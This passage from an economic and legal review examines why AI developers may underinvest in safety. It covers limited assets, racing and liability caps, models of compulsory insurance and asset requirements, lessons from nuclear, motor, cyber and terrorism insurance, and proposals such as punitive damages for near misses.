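expected bill = chance of an accident × chance that a court holds the developer liable × the smaller of the harm and what the developer can pay.

If the developer has only a 50% chance of being held liable for a $100 billion accident, its expected bill is $50 billion. More assets wouldn't change this, because it can already pay the full amount. Doubtful liability is therefore a different problem from the floor, though both let a developer ignore part of the harm.

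Companies buy insurance for their directors and officers, which can pay when someone sues a manager personally. This limits what the people making the decisions stand to lose. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing mentions the rising cost of this insurance.

### The dispute over the main cause

Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem. He had argued the opposite in earlier work, and he says the legal scholar Gabriel Weil does too. Friedman does not rank inability to pay against his other two causes, the race between developers and slow regulation, but he argues that the race makes the judgment-proof problem worse.

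Trout gives more weight to the race. He estimates that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Industry leaders also say that the first company to reach human-level AI will decide the future of humanity. Trout argues that people who believe this will act on it, so it hardly matters whether they are right.

Competition encourages some safety work. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a company that solved the problem would gain an advantage. But preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers, and a start-up under pressure to raise revenue may not be able to wait for the benefits. Trout points to reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

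Anthropic also warns in its filing that delaying or withholding a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can speed up the development of better AI. But lawyers list anything that might go wrong in these documents, so the warning shows that Anthropic recognizes the competitive pressure without showing how strong it is.

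Safety research also benefits people other than the developer that funds it. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this to making a house fire-resistant, which also protects the neighbors. A developer that funds a new safety method pays the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the result. Friedman agrees that this discourages research on keeping AI systems under control, but he thinks developers' inability to pay damages also discourages it.

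A developer would also bear only part of the reputational damage from its own accident, because an AI equivalent of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island would hurt every developer. Trout also lists overconfidence as a cause.

To show that money is not the main issue, Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. His gut answer is no. He may well be right, but that would not show that the floor on losses is unimportant. A company worth $300 billion that moves $80 billion into cash has no more to lose than before. If it fears a disaster costing trillions, the theory of judgment-proof firms also predicts that such a rule would change little.

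His $20 billion figure has a similar problem. Insurance of that size would add little to what the richest developers can already pay, but the trillions they could never pay may still matter. Much of the disagreement depends on the size of the accident. Trout is right about Alphabet, and now about Anthropic, if the accident costs $20 billion, but Friedman is right that no developer could pay for one on the scale of the pandemic.

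Trout's better argument is that the basic model leaves out future profits and anything else a firm's leaders care about. Anthropic's valuation supports him, since its owners could lose about seven times the company's cash. Whether $1.5 trillion is enough again depends on the size of the disaster.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, which he says did not fund the research. He plays down developers' inability to pay, which is the usual argument for compulsory insurance, so his ranking of the causes does not obviously help his employer. But he also argues that insurers can correct several of the other problems and that the government should require some developers to buy insurance. His job is a better reason to question those conclusions than to question his ranking.

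### Why conduct cannot settle it

Any of these causes could lead a developer to cut a month of safety tests to a week.

Comparing rich and poor developers would not show whether having less to lose makes them take more risks. If start-ups took more risks than Alphabet, that would fit the theory that a floor on losses encourages risk-taking, but start-ups also need revenue more urgently and may attract more optimistic founders. Following one company over time has the same weakness. Anthropic's value rose about 25-fold between mid-2025 and November 2026, a far larger change than the Texas bond requirement made to any driller's finances. But its competitors also changed, and its models became more capable, so the harm they could cause may have grown. An increase in its safety spending could therefore have causes other than having more to lose.

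Each of several causes can also be enough on its own. In the launch example at the beginning, the developer had assets of $20 billion and risked $500 billion of harm to gain $2 billion. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what the developer does without a rival and with one that would take $4 billion of its business while it waited.

| | Average result of launching | Result of waiting | Decision |
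|---|---|---|---|
| Losses stop at 20, with a rival | +1.78 | −4 | Launch |
| Losses stop at 20, no rival | +1.78 | 0 | Launch |
| Full liability, with a rival | −3.02 | −4 | Launch |
| Full liability, no rival | −3.02 | 0 | Wait |

With these numbers, the developer waits only if both the floor on its losses and the race are removed, so neither is the main cause. If the government made the developer fully liable but the race continued, the developer would still launch, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the floor had never mattered. Ending the race but keeping the floor could lead to the same mistake about the race.

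## Economic models of insurance, asset requirements and liability rules

A government can increase what a firm stands to lose without knowing whether limited liability or competition makes it reckless. It can require the firm to buy insurance, bar firms with too few assets, or give accident victims' claims priority over lenders'. Economists have modeled all three remedies, and how well they work depends on details such as how much an insurer can observe of a firm's behavior.

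### Premiums that do and do not follow care

Many governments allow people to drive or transport hazardous waste only if they could pay a set amount after an accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models the usual version of this rule, in which insurance coverage counts toward the amount, along with whatever assets remain after paying the premium. The model assumes that insurers charge fair premiums and that injurers face strict liability.

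The firm in the earlier care model has assets of $20 billion and could cause harm of $500 billion. If the rule sets the required amount at $120 billion, the firm has to buy a little over $100 billion of coverage.

| | Care | Chance of an accident | Premium | Firm's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.4 | 7.1% | none | 1.8 | 35.8 |
| Premium follows care | 2.5 | 2.9% | 3.0 | 5.9 | 16.9 |
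| Premium ignores care | 0 | 10% | 11.1 | 12.0 | 50.0 |

If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, taking more care lowers the premium, so the firm behaves as if it had 120 to lose. If the insurer can't see how careful the firm is, the firm pays the same premium whatever it does. The premium leaves it with only 8.9 to lose, and it stops taking any care. The insurer expects this and sets the premium for a 10% chance of an accident.

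The firm becomes careless because the premium has already taken more than half of its assets. This differs from ordinary moral hazard because the firm would lose everything in an accident with or without coverage. Trout adds that moral hazard is usually worse in liability insurance than in insurance against one's own losses, because people still have reason to avoid injuring themselves.

Even a premium that ignores care can help, because it makes the activity more expensive. If the activity earns only 5, the uninsured firm still goes ahead, as in the earlier example, but a firm under either kind of compulsory insurance does not. If the activity earns 40, all three firms go ahead. Society then gains 4.2 with no insurance and 23.1 with a premium that reflects care, but loses 10 with a premium that ignores it. Insurance that can't reward care therefore helps only when the benefit of less activity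 outweighs the harm from less care.

The difference is greater with full coverage. A premium based on the firm's care would lead it to take efficient care, but an insurer that couldn't observe care would have to charge 53, which is more than the firm owns. Shavell's model also assumes that insurers can always pay. An insurer with 20 billion that promised to cover 500 billion would itself be judgment-proof, and would have little reason to price or prevent the part of the loss it couldn't pay.

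### Shutting out firms with few assets

A minimum asset requirement can be enforced without monitoring the firm's care. In Shavell's model, it excludes the parties that would take the least care and have the least reason to stay out of the activity on their own. It doesn't make anyone more careful, because each party's assets are fixed.

An asset requirement also excludes some firms that ought to operate. The uninsured firm with assets of 20 is careless, but if its activity earns 40, society is still 4.2 better off with it. A requirement of 100 would exclude it. The regulator in the model can see a firm's assets but not its care or its earnings, so it can't make exceptions for the valuable firms. Shavell finds that a requirement can be worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is less than the average harm when nobody takes care (50 in this example).

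The best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm a firm could cause. If the harm is 500, a firm with assets of 499 behaves almost exactly like a firm with 500, so excluding it would prevent very little carelessness and lose nearly all the benefit of its activity.

If owners can add money, an asset requirement also improves care, because companies with more assets take more care. Shavell says this possibility justifies a higher requirement, though still one below the harm if raising money is costly. *Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves* (Seshimo, 2024) proposes using insurance to encourage owners to add money. Companies would have to insure only the liability left after victims had taken all their assets, and Seshimo concludes that they would sell shares to build a reserve big enough for the largest liability they anticipate. A factory's owners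 could plausibly do this, but no company could raise a reserve for a $16 trillion disaster.

Shavell shows that insurance requirements are better than asset requirements if insurers can observe care, but that either may be better if they can't. In one of his examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, however careful people are. The activity is worth 5 to two-thirds of people and 15 to the rest. An asset requirement must be at least 50 to deter the first group, but that also excludes anyone in the second group with assets below 50. Compulsory insurance costs 10, which deters the first group and lets anyone in the second group take part if they can pay the premium.

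His example of the opposite result depends on a narrower margin. Care costing 2.49 cuts the chance of the same harm from 15% to 10%. For someone with 50 to lose, this reduces their expected loss by 2.50, so care is barely worthwhile. A premium of more than 0.2 is enough to make it not worthwhile. The example proves that insurance can do worse than an asset requirement, but the margin is so thin that the example is little evidence of how often that happens.

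Most of this analysis concerns individuals, such as drivers, whose enjoyment of a trip doesn't give them money to pay a premium. Firms can often borrow against their expected profits, so a premium is less likely to keep a worthwhile business from operating. Shavell therefore favors full compulsory insurance for firms if insurers can observe their care and the victims are outsiders. If the victims are customers, he thinks such requirements tend to do harm, because customers who know the risk will already pay less for a dangerous product.

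### When the firm controls the size of the harm

Shavell's results change if precautions limit the damage instead of preventing the accident. In the earlier containment example, a firm needed assets of 150 before it would pay 1 to reduce the harm of a disaster from 500 to 50. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) adds such precautions to Shavell's model.

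Care no longer rises gradually with assets. A firm with assets of 149 takes no care, just like a firm with 10, so Shavell's reason for admitting firms that fall slightly short no longer applies. The best policy may be to exclude every firm with less than 150, although a firm that contained the disaster would cause harm of only 50. This depends on the value of the activity. With a 1% chance of disaster, a firm that takes no care causes harm of 5 on average. If the activity is worth an average of 4 to the firms just below the threshold that would undertake it, the regulator should exclude them all, but if it is worth 8, the regulator should admit at least some of them.

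Kim and Koh also find that letting firms meet the requirement with insurance does at least as well as not allowing it, provided the regulator chooses the best requirement in each case. The requirement should be at least as strict when insurance is allowed. They see no moral hazard here, because precautions don't affect the chance of an accident and so don't affect the premium. But in their equations the insurer pays a fixed sum after any accident, and a firm that has limited the damage keeps whatever its victims don't claim. Ordinary liability insurance pays only what the firm owes, so the insurer would collect most of the savings from containment. The firm would then have little reason to pay for containment unless the premium reflected those savings.

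### Borrowing to keep assets from victims

Owners can also make a firm judgment-proof on purpose. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) begins with New York taxis, whose accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s. A taxi company's most valuable asset was its medallion, a license worth about $275,000, but owners had often borrowed so much against their medallions that victims who won in court could collect little. The loans were senior debt, so lenders were paid before accident victims.

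In Che and Spier's example, an owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion and will also earn $200. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. Taking care requires effort worth $18 and reduces the probability of an accident from 20% to 10%. If the loan is senior, the lender is sure of repayment and charges no interest. The owner has the $200 of earnings to lose, so taking care reduces the owner's expected loss by $20, which is more than the $18 of effort.

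But the owner can borrow another $200 against the earnings and spend it, leaving nothing to lose and no reason to take care. Paying victims before lenders would stop this, because extra borrowing would no longer keep the earnings from victims. However, the lender could then lose money in an accident and would charge at least 11% interest. The owner would have to repay $333 instead of $300, leaving at most $167 to lose. Care would then save the owner only $16.70, too little to make it worthwhile.

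| Rule | Most the owner has to lose | Care | Victims collect after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, owner borrows $500 | $0 | No | $0 |
| Victims paid before lenders | $167 | No | $500 |
| Lender liable for unpaid harm | $111 | No | $1,000 |
| Lenders paid first, up to $300 only | $200 | Yes | $200 |

Che and Spier prefer the last rule, which protects lenders only up to the amount the business needs. It produces the most care but pays victims much less than putting them ahead of lenders or making lenders liable would. A court wouldn't need to know the exact amount. A limit somewhat below $300 is better than putting all lenders behind victims, and one somewhat above it is better than no rule.

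The argument assumes that the lender can't see how careful the owner is. If the lender could see this and punish carelessness through the loan terms, making the lender liable for all the unpaid harm would produce efficient care. Paying victims first also works well when a firm could cover the worst accident and still repay its loan, since the lender then has no reason to charge more.

Renting can have the same effect as borrowing. Che and Spier note that a parent company can own the valuable assets and lease them to the subsidiary that does the dangerous work. An asset requirement would also be easy to meet on paper if the regulator counted a firm's assets without subtracting its secured debts.

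### Testing AI systems before making developers pay

The models so far assume that everyone knows how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, a developer chooses how novel to make an AI system. More novel systems are more useful, but their effects on outsiders are less predictable. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or try it on a small group before deciding.

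In this model, full liability produces the best outcome, but regulatory approval alone doesn't, because developers still design systems that are too risky. If the law caps a developer's liability at its revenue, the developer releases some systems that it should have tested. Mandatory testing followed by capped liability gives the best outcome whenever testing is worthwhile, and when it isn't, the only loss is a short delay.

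Suppose a system brings in revenue of 10. If the test reveals harm of 4, the developer pays 4, keeps 6 and rightly releases the system. If the test reveals harm of 200, the developer would have to pay out all 10 and would also suffer its own small share of the harm, so it withdraws the system. The liability cap does no damage here because the developer knows before release that it would reach the cap.

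Now suppose the test leaves a 10% chance of harm of 200 and a 90% chance of none. The average harm is 20, twice the revenue, but the developer expects to pay only 1. It expects to keep 9, so it releases the system. The favorable result therefore requires a conclusive test, which is hard to get when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

In a later version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) allow tests to leave some doubt, and capped liability then fails even after testing. They also allow developers to be more optimistic than the regulator. In that case even uncapped liability fails, because a developer that expects no harm does not expect to pay damages. A tax based on expected harm could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

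Their new recommendation is that the regulator limit the number of users during the test, then approve the system or order its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs to do this. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a test done voluntarily. They add that, for developers with limited liability, compulsory insurance and other measures that apply before harm occurs work better than awarding damages afterwards.

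Approval does better in the new model partly because the model assumes the developer has already designed the system. It therefore doesn't address the earlier objection that developers facing only an approval rule would aim for too much novelty. Outcomes in the new model are also evaluated using the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that overestimated the danger would block useful systems and this would count as a success.

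Both versions also assume that harm grows with the number of users and that a developer can withdraw a system after testing it. The test itself would be dangerous if a system could cause a catastrophe with only a hundred users. In the 2026 version, the regulator decides based on its best estimate before anyone uses the system if the release can't be undone, as when a developer lets anyone download a model.

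### Whether firms will look for harm themselves

Compulsory testing matters more if firms don't want to discover what their products do. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can investigate possible harms while developing a product, but only by diverting resources from development. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on sale, and can't fine the firm without evidence of harm.

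They find that fines, bans and investigation budgets can make the regulator act efficiently, but the firm then does no investigation. If the regulator would allow a product whose effects are unknown, evidence of harm can only lead to a fine. If it would ban such a product, evidence could prevent the ban, but the maximum fine would take all the profit. To get firms to investigate, the government has to accept worse decisions by the regulator, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large.

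Competition makes each firm investigate risks less, because a firm that diverts resources to this work may lose the market to a rival. The total amount of investigation can still rise, since several firms are doing it. This is more likely when luck largely decides which firm wins, because investigating then reduces a firm's chance of winning by less.

### Charging extra for ordinary accidents

If a company could never pay for an extreme disaster, courts might make it pay more for ordinary accidents instead. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) study this approach for products that share control with a human user, such as self-driving cars. Both the AI and the user can cause accidents that hurt other people, and the AI also creates a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. Chen and Hua find that damages above the actual harm in ordinary accidents can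 stop companies from giving the AI too much autonomy, and can benefit society even if they reduce research spending.

Suppose a carmaker lets its software do more of the driving. This adds $10 million a year in harm from ordinary accidents and an extreme risk whose expected harm is $2 million a year, none of which the company would pay for. If courts charge the company 120% of the ordinary damages, it pays $12 million a year, the same as the total expected harm. Research that made both kinds of accident 10% less likely would then save the company $1.2 million a year, the same amount it would save society. But research that removed only the extreme risk would save the company nothing.

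That difference matches their conclusion that a well-designed liability rule can bring about the right amount of research into making AI safer in general, but not of research aimed only at extreme risks. In the later journal version, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting those risks can do better. If the company could pay for the extreme harm, full liability would make the surcharge unnecessary. The surcharge would discourage the wrong things if extreme risks didn't rise and fall with ordinary accidents.

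Che and Spier are more skeptical of inflated damages. A bankrupt firm can't pay them, so they fall mainly on firms that have caused small harms and are still solvent. Inflated damages also give an owner with assets to protect another reason to borrow against those assets.

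## What compulsory insurance did in nuclear power and other industries

In the economic models, compulsory insurance makes a firm more careful only if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and lower its premium for taking them. American nuclear power is the best historical case for judging whether insurers can do this when one accident could ruin the firm.

### Nuclear power's two layers of cover

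In the early days of nuclear power, insurers would not cover reactors, and most electric utilities refused to build them without cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. According to Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, Congress wanted to guarantee money for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment. As later amended, the Act pays for an accident at a large reactor in this order:

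1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all 95 large reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion.
3. Above that limit, the operators owe nothing. Congress decides whether to pay more, and the Act does not say where the money would come from.

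These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), and the main amounts had not changed by August 2026. *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, in the online code of federal rules (eCFR), requires operators to prove every year that they could pay their share, for example with a bond or sufficient cash flow. If an operator fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can pay on its behalf and then claim the operator's property. After a severe release of radiation, operators must give up most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless.

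The first layer is cheap. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The layer's largest test was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of the $140 million then available.

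No accident has ever led to claims large enough to reach the second layer. Three Mile Island therefore shows that the scheme can pay modest claims quickly, but not that it could handle claims of $16 billion. Operators have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so collecting the full second layer would take more than six years.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics object that operators pay nothing for damage above the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that operators' liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the cap would apply to each reactor separately. Victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining $42 billion or more.

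The value of this subsidy depends on how often such accidents happen. Trout cites a 1975 government study that estimated serious reactor damage would occur once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year), and a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected it about once in 400 reactor-years. If every such accident exceeded the cap by $42 billion, the cap would be worth $2.1 million per reactor each year on the first estimate and $105 million on the second.

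The second figure is much too high an estimate of the subsidy, because a damaged reactor may release little radiation, as at Three Mile Island. But even the first figure is more than the average premium of about $1.5 million for a whole site. Both figures also assume that an operator without a cap could pay the extra $42 billion.

The main reply to the critics disputes that assumption. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, an earlier paper on what AI policy could learn from nuclear power, points out that bankruptcy caps liability anyway. A legal cap set well above operators' assets, combined with compulsory insurance, can therefore leave victims better off than unlimited liability that nobody can pay. The NRC took a similar view in its 2021 report to Congress, which recommended only modest changes because the Act resolves claims promptly and fairly.

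This answers concerns about compensation better than concerns about incentives. Suppose an operator with one reactor and $10 billion in other assets causes $16.3 billion of damage to the public. Without the Act, it would lose the whole $10 billion. Under the Act, its insurer pays the first $500 million, and the operator pays about $166 million of the rest, the same as an operator whose reactor had no accident. It still loses its reactor, but it has far less reason to protect the neighbors. The scheme therefore encourages safety only if insurers or other operators watch each plant closely enough to make up for this weaker incentive.

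### How insurers and operators watched the plants

ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adds a surcharge to the premium when an inspection goes badly. Trout reports that ANI's ratings agree fairly well with the NRC's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate of the overall danger, about one in 400, had been closer to the truth than the government's.

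Yet ANI was already insuring Three Mile Island when the accident happened. Trout grants that skeptics have a point here, though nobody knows how many accidents there would have been without ANI.

The second layer had not prompted operators to police one another either. Congress added it in 1975, which gave every operator a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country, but operators created no effective body to monitor safety until after the accident, when public opposition and tighter regulation were hurting the whole industry. They then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice, relying mostly on peer pressure.

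Insurance gave INPO more power. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring operators to insure the cost of cleaning up their own sites, now for at least $1.06 billion. The only current seller of this insurance is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders. NEIL insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. In one case, after a company ignored warnings, INPO passed them to the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

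Operators' shared interest in their reputation sometimes discouraged openness. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

Researchers who have studied INPO regard it as unusually effective. But federal regulation tightened at the same time, and the NRC could revoke a license if peer pressure failed. No comparable group of American reactors operated without compulsory insurance, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in safety the insurance caused.

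### Motor insurance and safer cars

Most American drivers must carry liability insurance, usually with a low limit. The driver owes any damages above that limit, but a victim may get nothing more if the driver has few assets. Insurers' clearest contribution to safety has been making cars safer. They developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and they lobbied the government to require airbags.

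Insurers have had some success with drivers too. In a study that Trout cites, drivers who let an insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer. These drivers volunteered, so the offer might do less for reckless ones. Another study he cites, from 2004, found strong evidence that having insurance makes drivers less careful. Insurers plainly helped make cars safer, but it is much less clear that compulsory insurance made people drive better.

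Pollution insurance has had similarly mixed results. Trout finds that it seems to reduce large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increases small, frequent pollution. This fits the Texas drilling bonds, which put an outside company's money at risk. The American oil spill fund compensates victims, but it gives no oil company a reason to be careful because it charges them all the same tax per barrel.

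### Why insurers often do little to reduce risk

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in an article for the Cato Institute that insurers can regulate safety better than governments can. Part of their argument is that government regulators have no special advantage in gathering information and receive no reward for doing their job well.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, replied in 2022 that this view confuses offsetting the carelessness that insurance causes with improving safety. Insurers use deductibles, exclusions and inspections to limit that carelessness, but safety improves only if insurers make their customers more careful than they would have been without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz think insurers seldom do this.

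Competition is one reason insurers may spend too little on preventing losses. Suppose an insurer spends $1 million teaching a factory to prevent fires, which cuts expected claims by $300,000 a year. A rival that spent nothing on the training can offer the factory a lower premium the next year. If the factory switches, the first insurer does not recover its $1 million. Insurers that lobbied for mandatory airbags avoided this problem because the requirement reduced claims for every insurer.

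Liability insurers pay what a court makes their customer pay, so they can also save money by helping the customer win lawsuits. This is cheaper than preventing accidents and can be as profitable. Trout considers this the worst way regulation by insurance can fail, and argues that strict liability makes it less likely because it leaves less for lawyers to dispute.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, has never been generally compulsory. Demand for it grew after California passed a law in 2002 that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. Victims then sued, and companies bought insurance against the legal costs. When a breach costs more than the policy covers, the company pays the rest.

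American officials hoped that this market would improve security. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to make it grow. They expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked and to give discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, conclude that the market grew but did little to strengthen security.

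The main obstacle was that insurers could not tell which customers were careful. They relied on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully answer that it uses a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, and still have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security paid about the same as before. In Shavell's model, insurance weakens care when premiums work this way.

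Insurers also had trouble learning from experience because companies concealed many attacks and attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) adds that the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because plaintiffs might obtain it. This reduced the customer's liability but deprived the insurer of evidence it needed to prevent later attacks.

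Insurance may have encouraged some cyberattacks. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that when insurers pay ransoms, they finance further hacking, which increases demand for insurance.

Others judge cyber insurance less harshly. Tech Policy Press credits insurers with making two-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. Trout notes that insurers have generally made money on cyber cover. In 2017, two major attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet claims came to 32% of premiums. He attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 largely to the pandemic, when employees moved to poorly protected home computers.

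Profits are still consistent with Schwarcz and Wolff's argument. An insurer can charge the right premium on average without knowing which of its customers are careless, but it can't reward precautions without knowing that. Allen similarly concludes that the market took about 20 years to mature and still lacks the means of verification that insurers would need to reduce risk instead of only pricing it.

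### Terrorism insurance

Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The September 11 attacks caused about $80 billion in damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold.

The government responded by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover, with public money covering part of the losses. Unlike the requirement in nuclear power, which applied to the buyers of insurance, this one applied to the sellers. The requirement restored the supply of cover and led insurers to model the risk, and there is some evidence that premiums now differ between industries.

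There is little sign that terrorism insurance prevented attacks. A building's owner has limited influence over terrorists, and guarding one building may send them to another. The main lesson is Trout's finding that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have identified, even when data are scarce, but badly with those they have not. Life insurers had planned for a surge in deaths and did well in the pandemic, while insurers of lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily.

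### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Four conditions help to explain why insurers did more for safety in some industries than in others.

| | Few policyholders | Precautions insurers can check | One or a few insurers | Slowly changing technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Motor vehicles | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Cyber | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Terrorism | No | Partly | No | No |
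| Frontier AI | Yes | Partly | Not yet | No |

None of these cases was an experiment, and four industries are too few to show which condition matters most. But motor insurers improved safety despite having millions of customers and many competitors. This suggests that having precautions an insurer can check and a technology that changes slowly may matter more than the number of insurers or customers. If so, the comparison is discouraging for frontier AI, because a law could create a single insurer for a handful of developers, but requiring insurance would not by itself slow the technology down.

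Nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from, but their engineers could inspect a valve or a cooling system and know roughly what would happen if it failed. AI insurers also have few accidents to learn from, and they lack a comparable theory of how AI systems fail. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make these systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing, so an insurer would not know what to require. They expect insurers to do better with self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide. Victims of harm involving other AI systems may never learn that AI was involved, for example when a model helps someone write malicious software.

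Existing insurance does not concentrate expertise in AI risk either. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions, and found AI risks scattered across several older kinds of policy, including cyber, crime and media insurance. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey and Abraham, 2025) predicts that the market will meet the need for AI cover, as it has for earlier kinds of liability. Abraham also doubts that insurers reduce risk, which is consistent with this prediction because insurers can pay for accidents without preventing them.

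In his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, published by LawAI, Trout argues for government intervention in the insurance market. He accepts that insurers will struggle to compare developers' safety, but argues that they could refuse to cover developers that lack certain safeguards, and that premiums based on company size would still make it more expensive to deploy risky systems widely. Such premiums affect a developer's activity level, and in Shavell's model this effect can be outweighed if insurance also makes the developer less careful.

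The nuclear industry responded to the same difficulty by having operators inspect one another, since they understood reactors best. AI developers have the equivalent knowledge, and Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a possible start, though he thinks it is far from being another INPO. Most electric utilities in 1979 served separate territories, so they lost little by helping a neighbor run its reactor safely. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from one would see a rival's most valuable secrets.

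## Proposals and laws to make AI developers bear catastrophic losses

If a court orders a developer that owns $20 billion to pay $1 trillion, the victims will collect at most $20 billion. Changing who can sue or what they must prove will not recover the rest. To deal with losses of that size, a law has to charge the developer before the disaster, or make someone with more money responsible and hope that they restrain the developer. Four academic proposals try to do this, but most of the bills that American lawmakers have drafted do not.

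### Charging for a disaster that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts that hear cases about small AI accidents to make developers pay for the risk they took of causing much larger ones. The courts would award punitive damages, which can be added to ordinary compensation. Suppose an AI agent causes $50 million of damage, and evidence at trial shows that the developer also ran a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected value of the larger loss is $1 billion, so the developer would pay $1 billion in punitive damages on top of the $50 million in compensation.

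If developers have 1,000 near misses of this kind for every disaster, the extra payments add up to $1 trillion, the cost of one disaster. A developer worth $20 billion could pay $1.05 billion after a near miss, but not $1 trillion after a disaster.

Weil would combine this with strict liability. Under negligence, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the accident, and courts do not count leaving the system unbuilt as one. Judges could adopt strict liability themselves by treating training unpredictable AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives.

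Punitive damages would need a bigger change, because current law requires malice or recklessness and has no precedent for basing the award on a disaster that did not happen. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will seldom allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 20 times. In an earlier case, however, the Court compared the award with the harm the defendant's conduct might have done, which is closer to Weil's approach. Weil looks mainly to legislatures for these changes, and legislatures can announce the rule before the first accident, whereas judges have to wait for a case.

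Weil's plan depends on near misses, which may not happen. If the most likely route to a catastrophe produces no smaller accidents first, no court will have a case in which to make developers pay for the risk. Weil accepts that the plan would deter little in that situation, or if developers merely expect it.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A filter that stopped an agent from making mistakes that cost $50 million would end the punitive awards, even if the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster stayed the same. Weil would therefore make the award depend on how closely the two risks are connected. It would be large if the cheapest way to prevent the small accident also makes the disaster less likely, and small otherwise. Chen and Hua's surcharge on ordinary accidents works only under a similar condition.

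Courts would also have to estimate odds that nobody has measured. A jury that put the risk at 1 in 10,000 would add $100 million, and one that put it at 1 in 100 would add $10 billion. Weil can reply that refusing to estimate the risk in effect sets it at zero, which is too low if the danger is real. But an estimate ten times too high could ruin a developer that had been reasonably careful.

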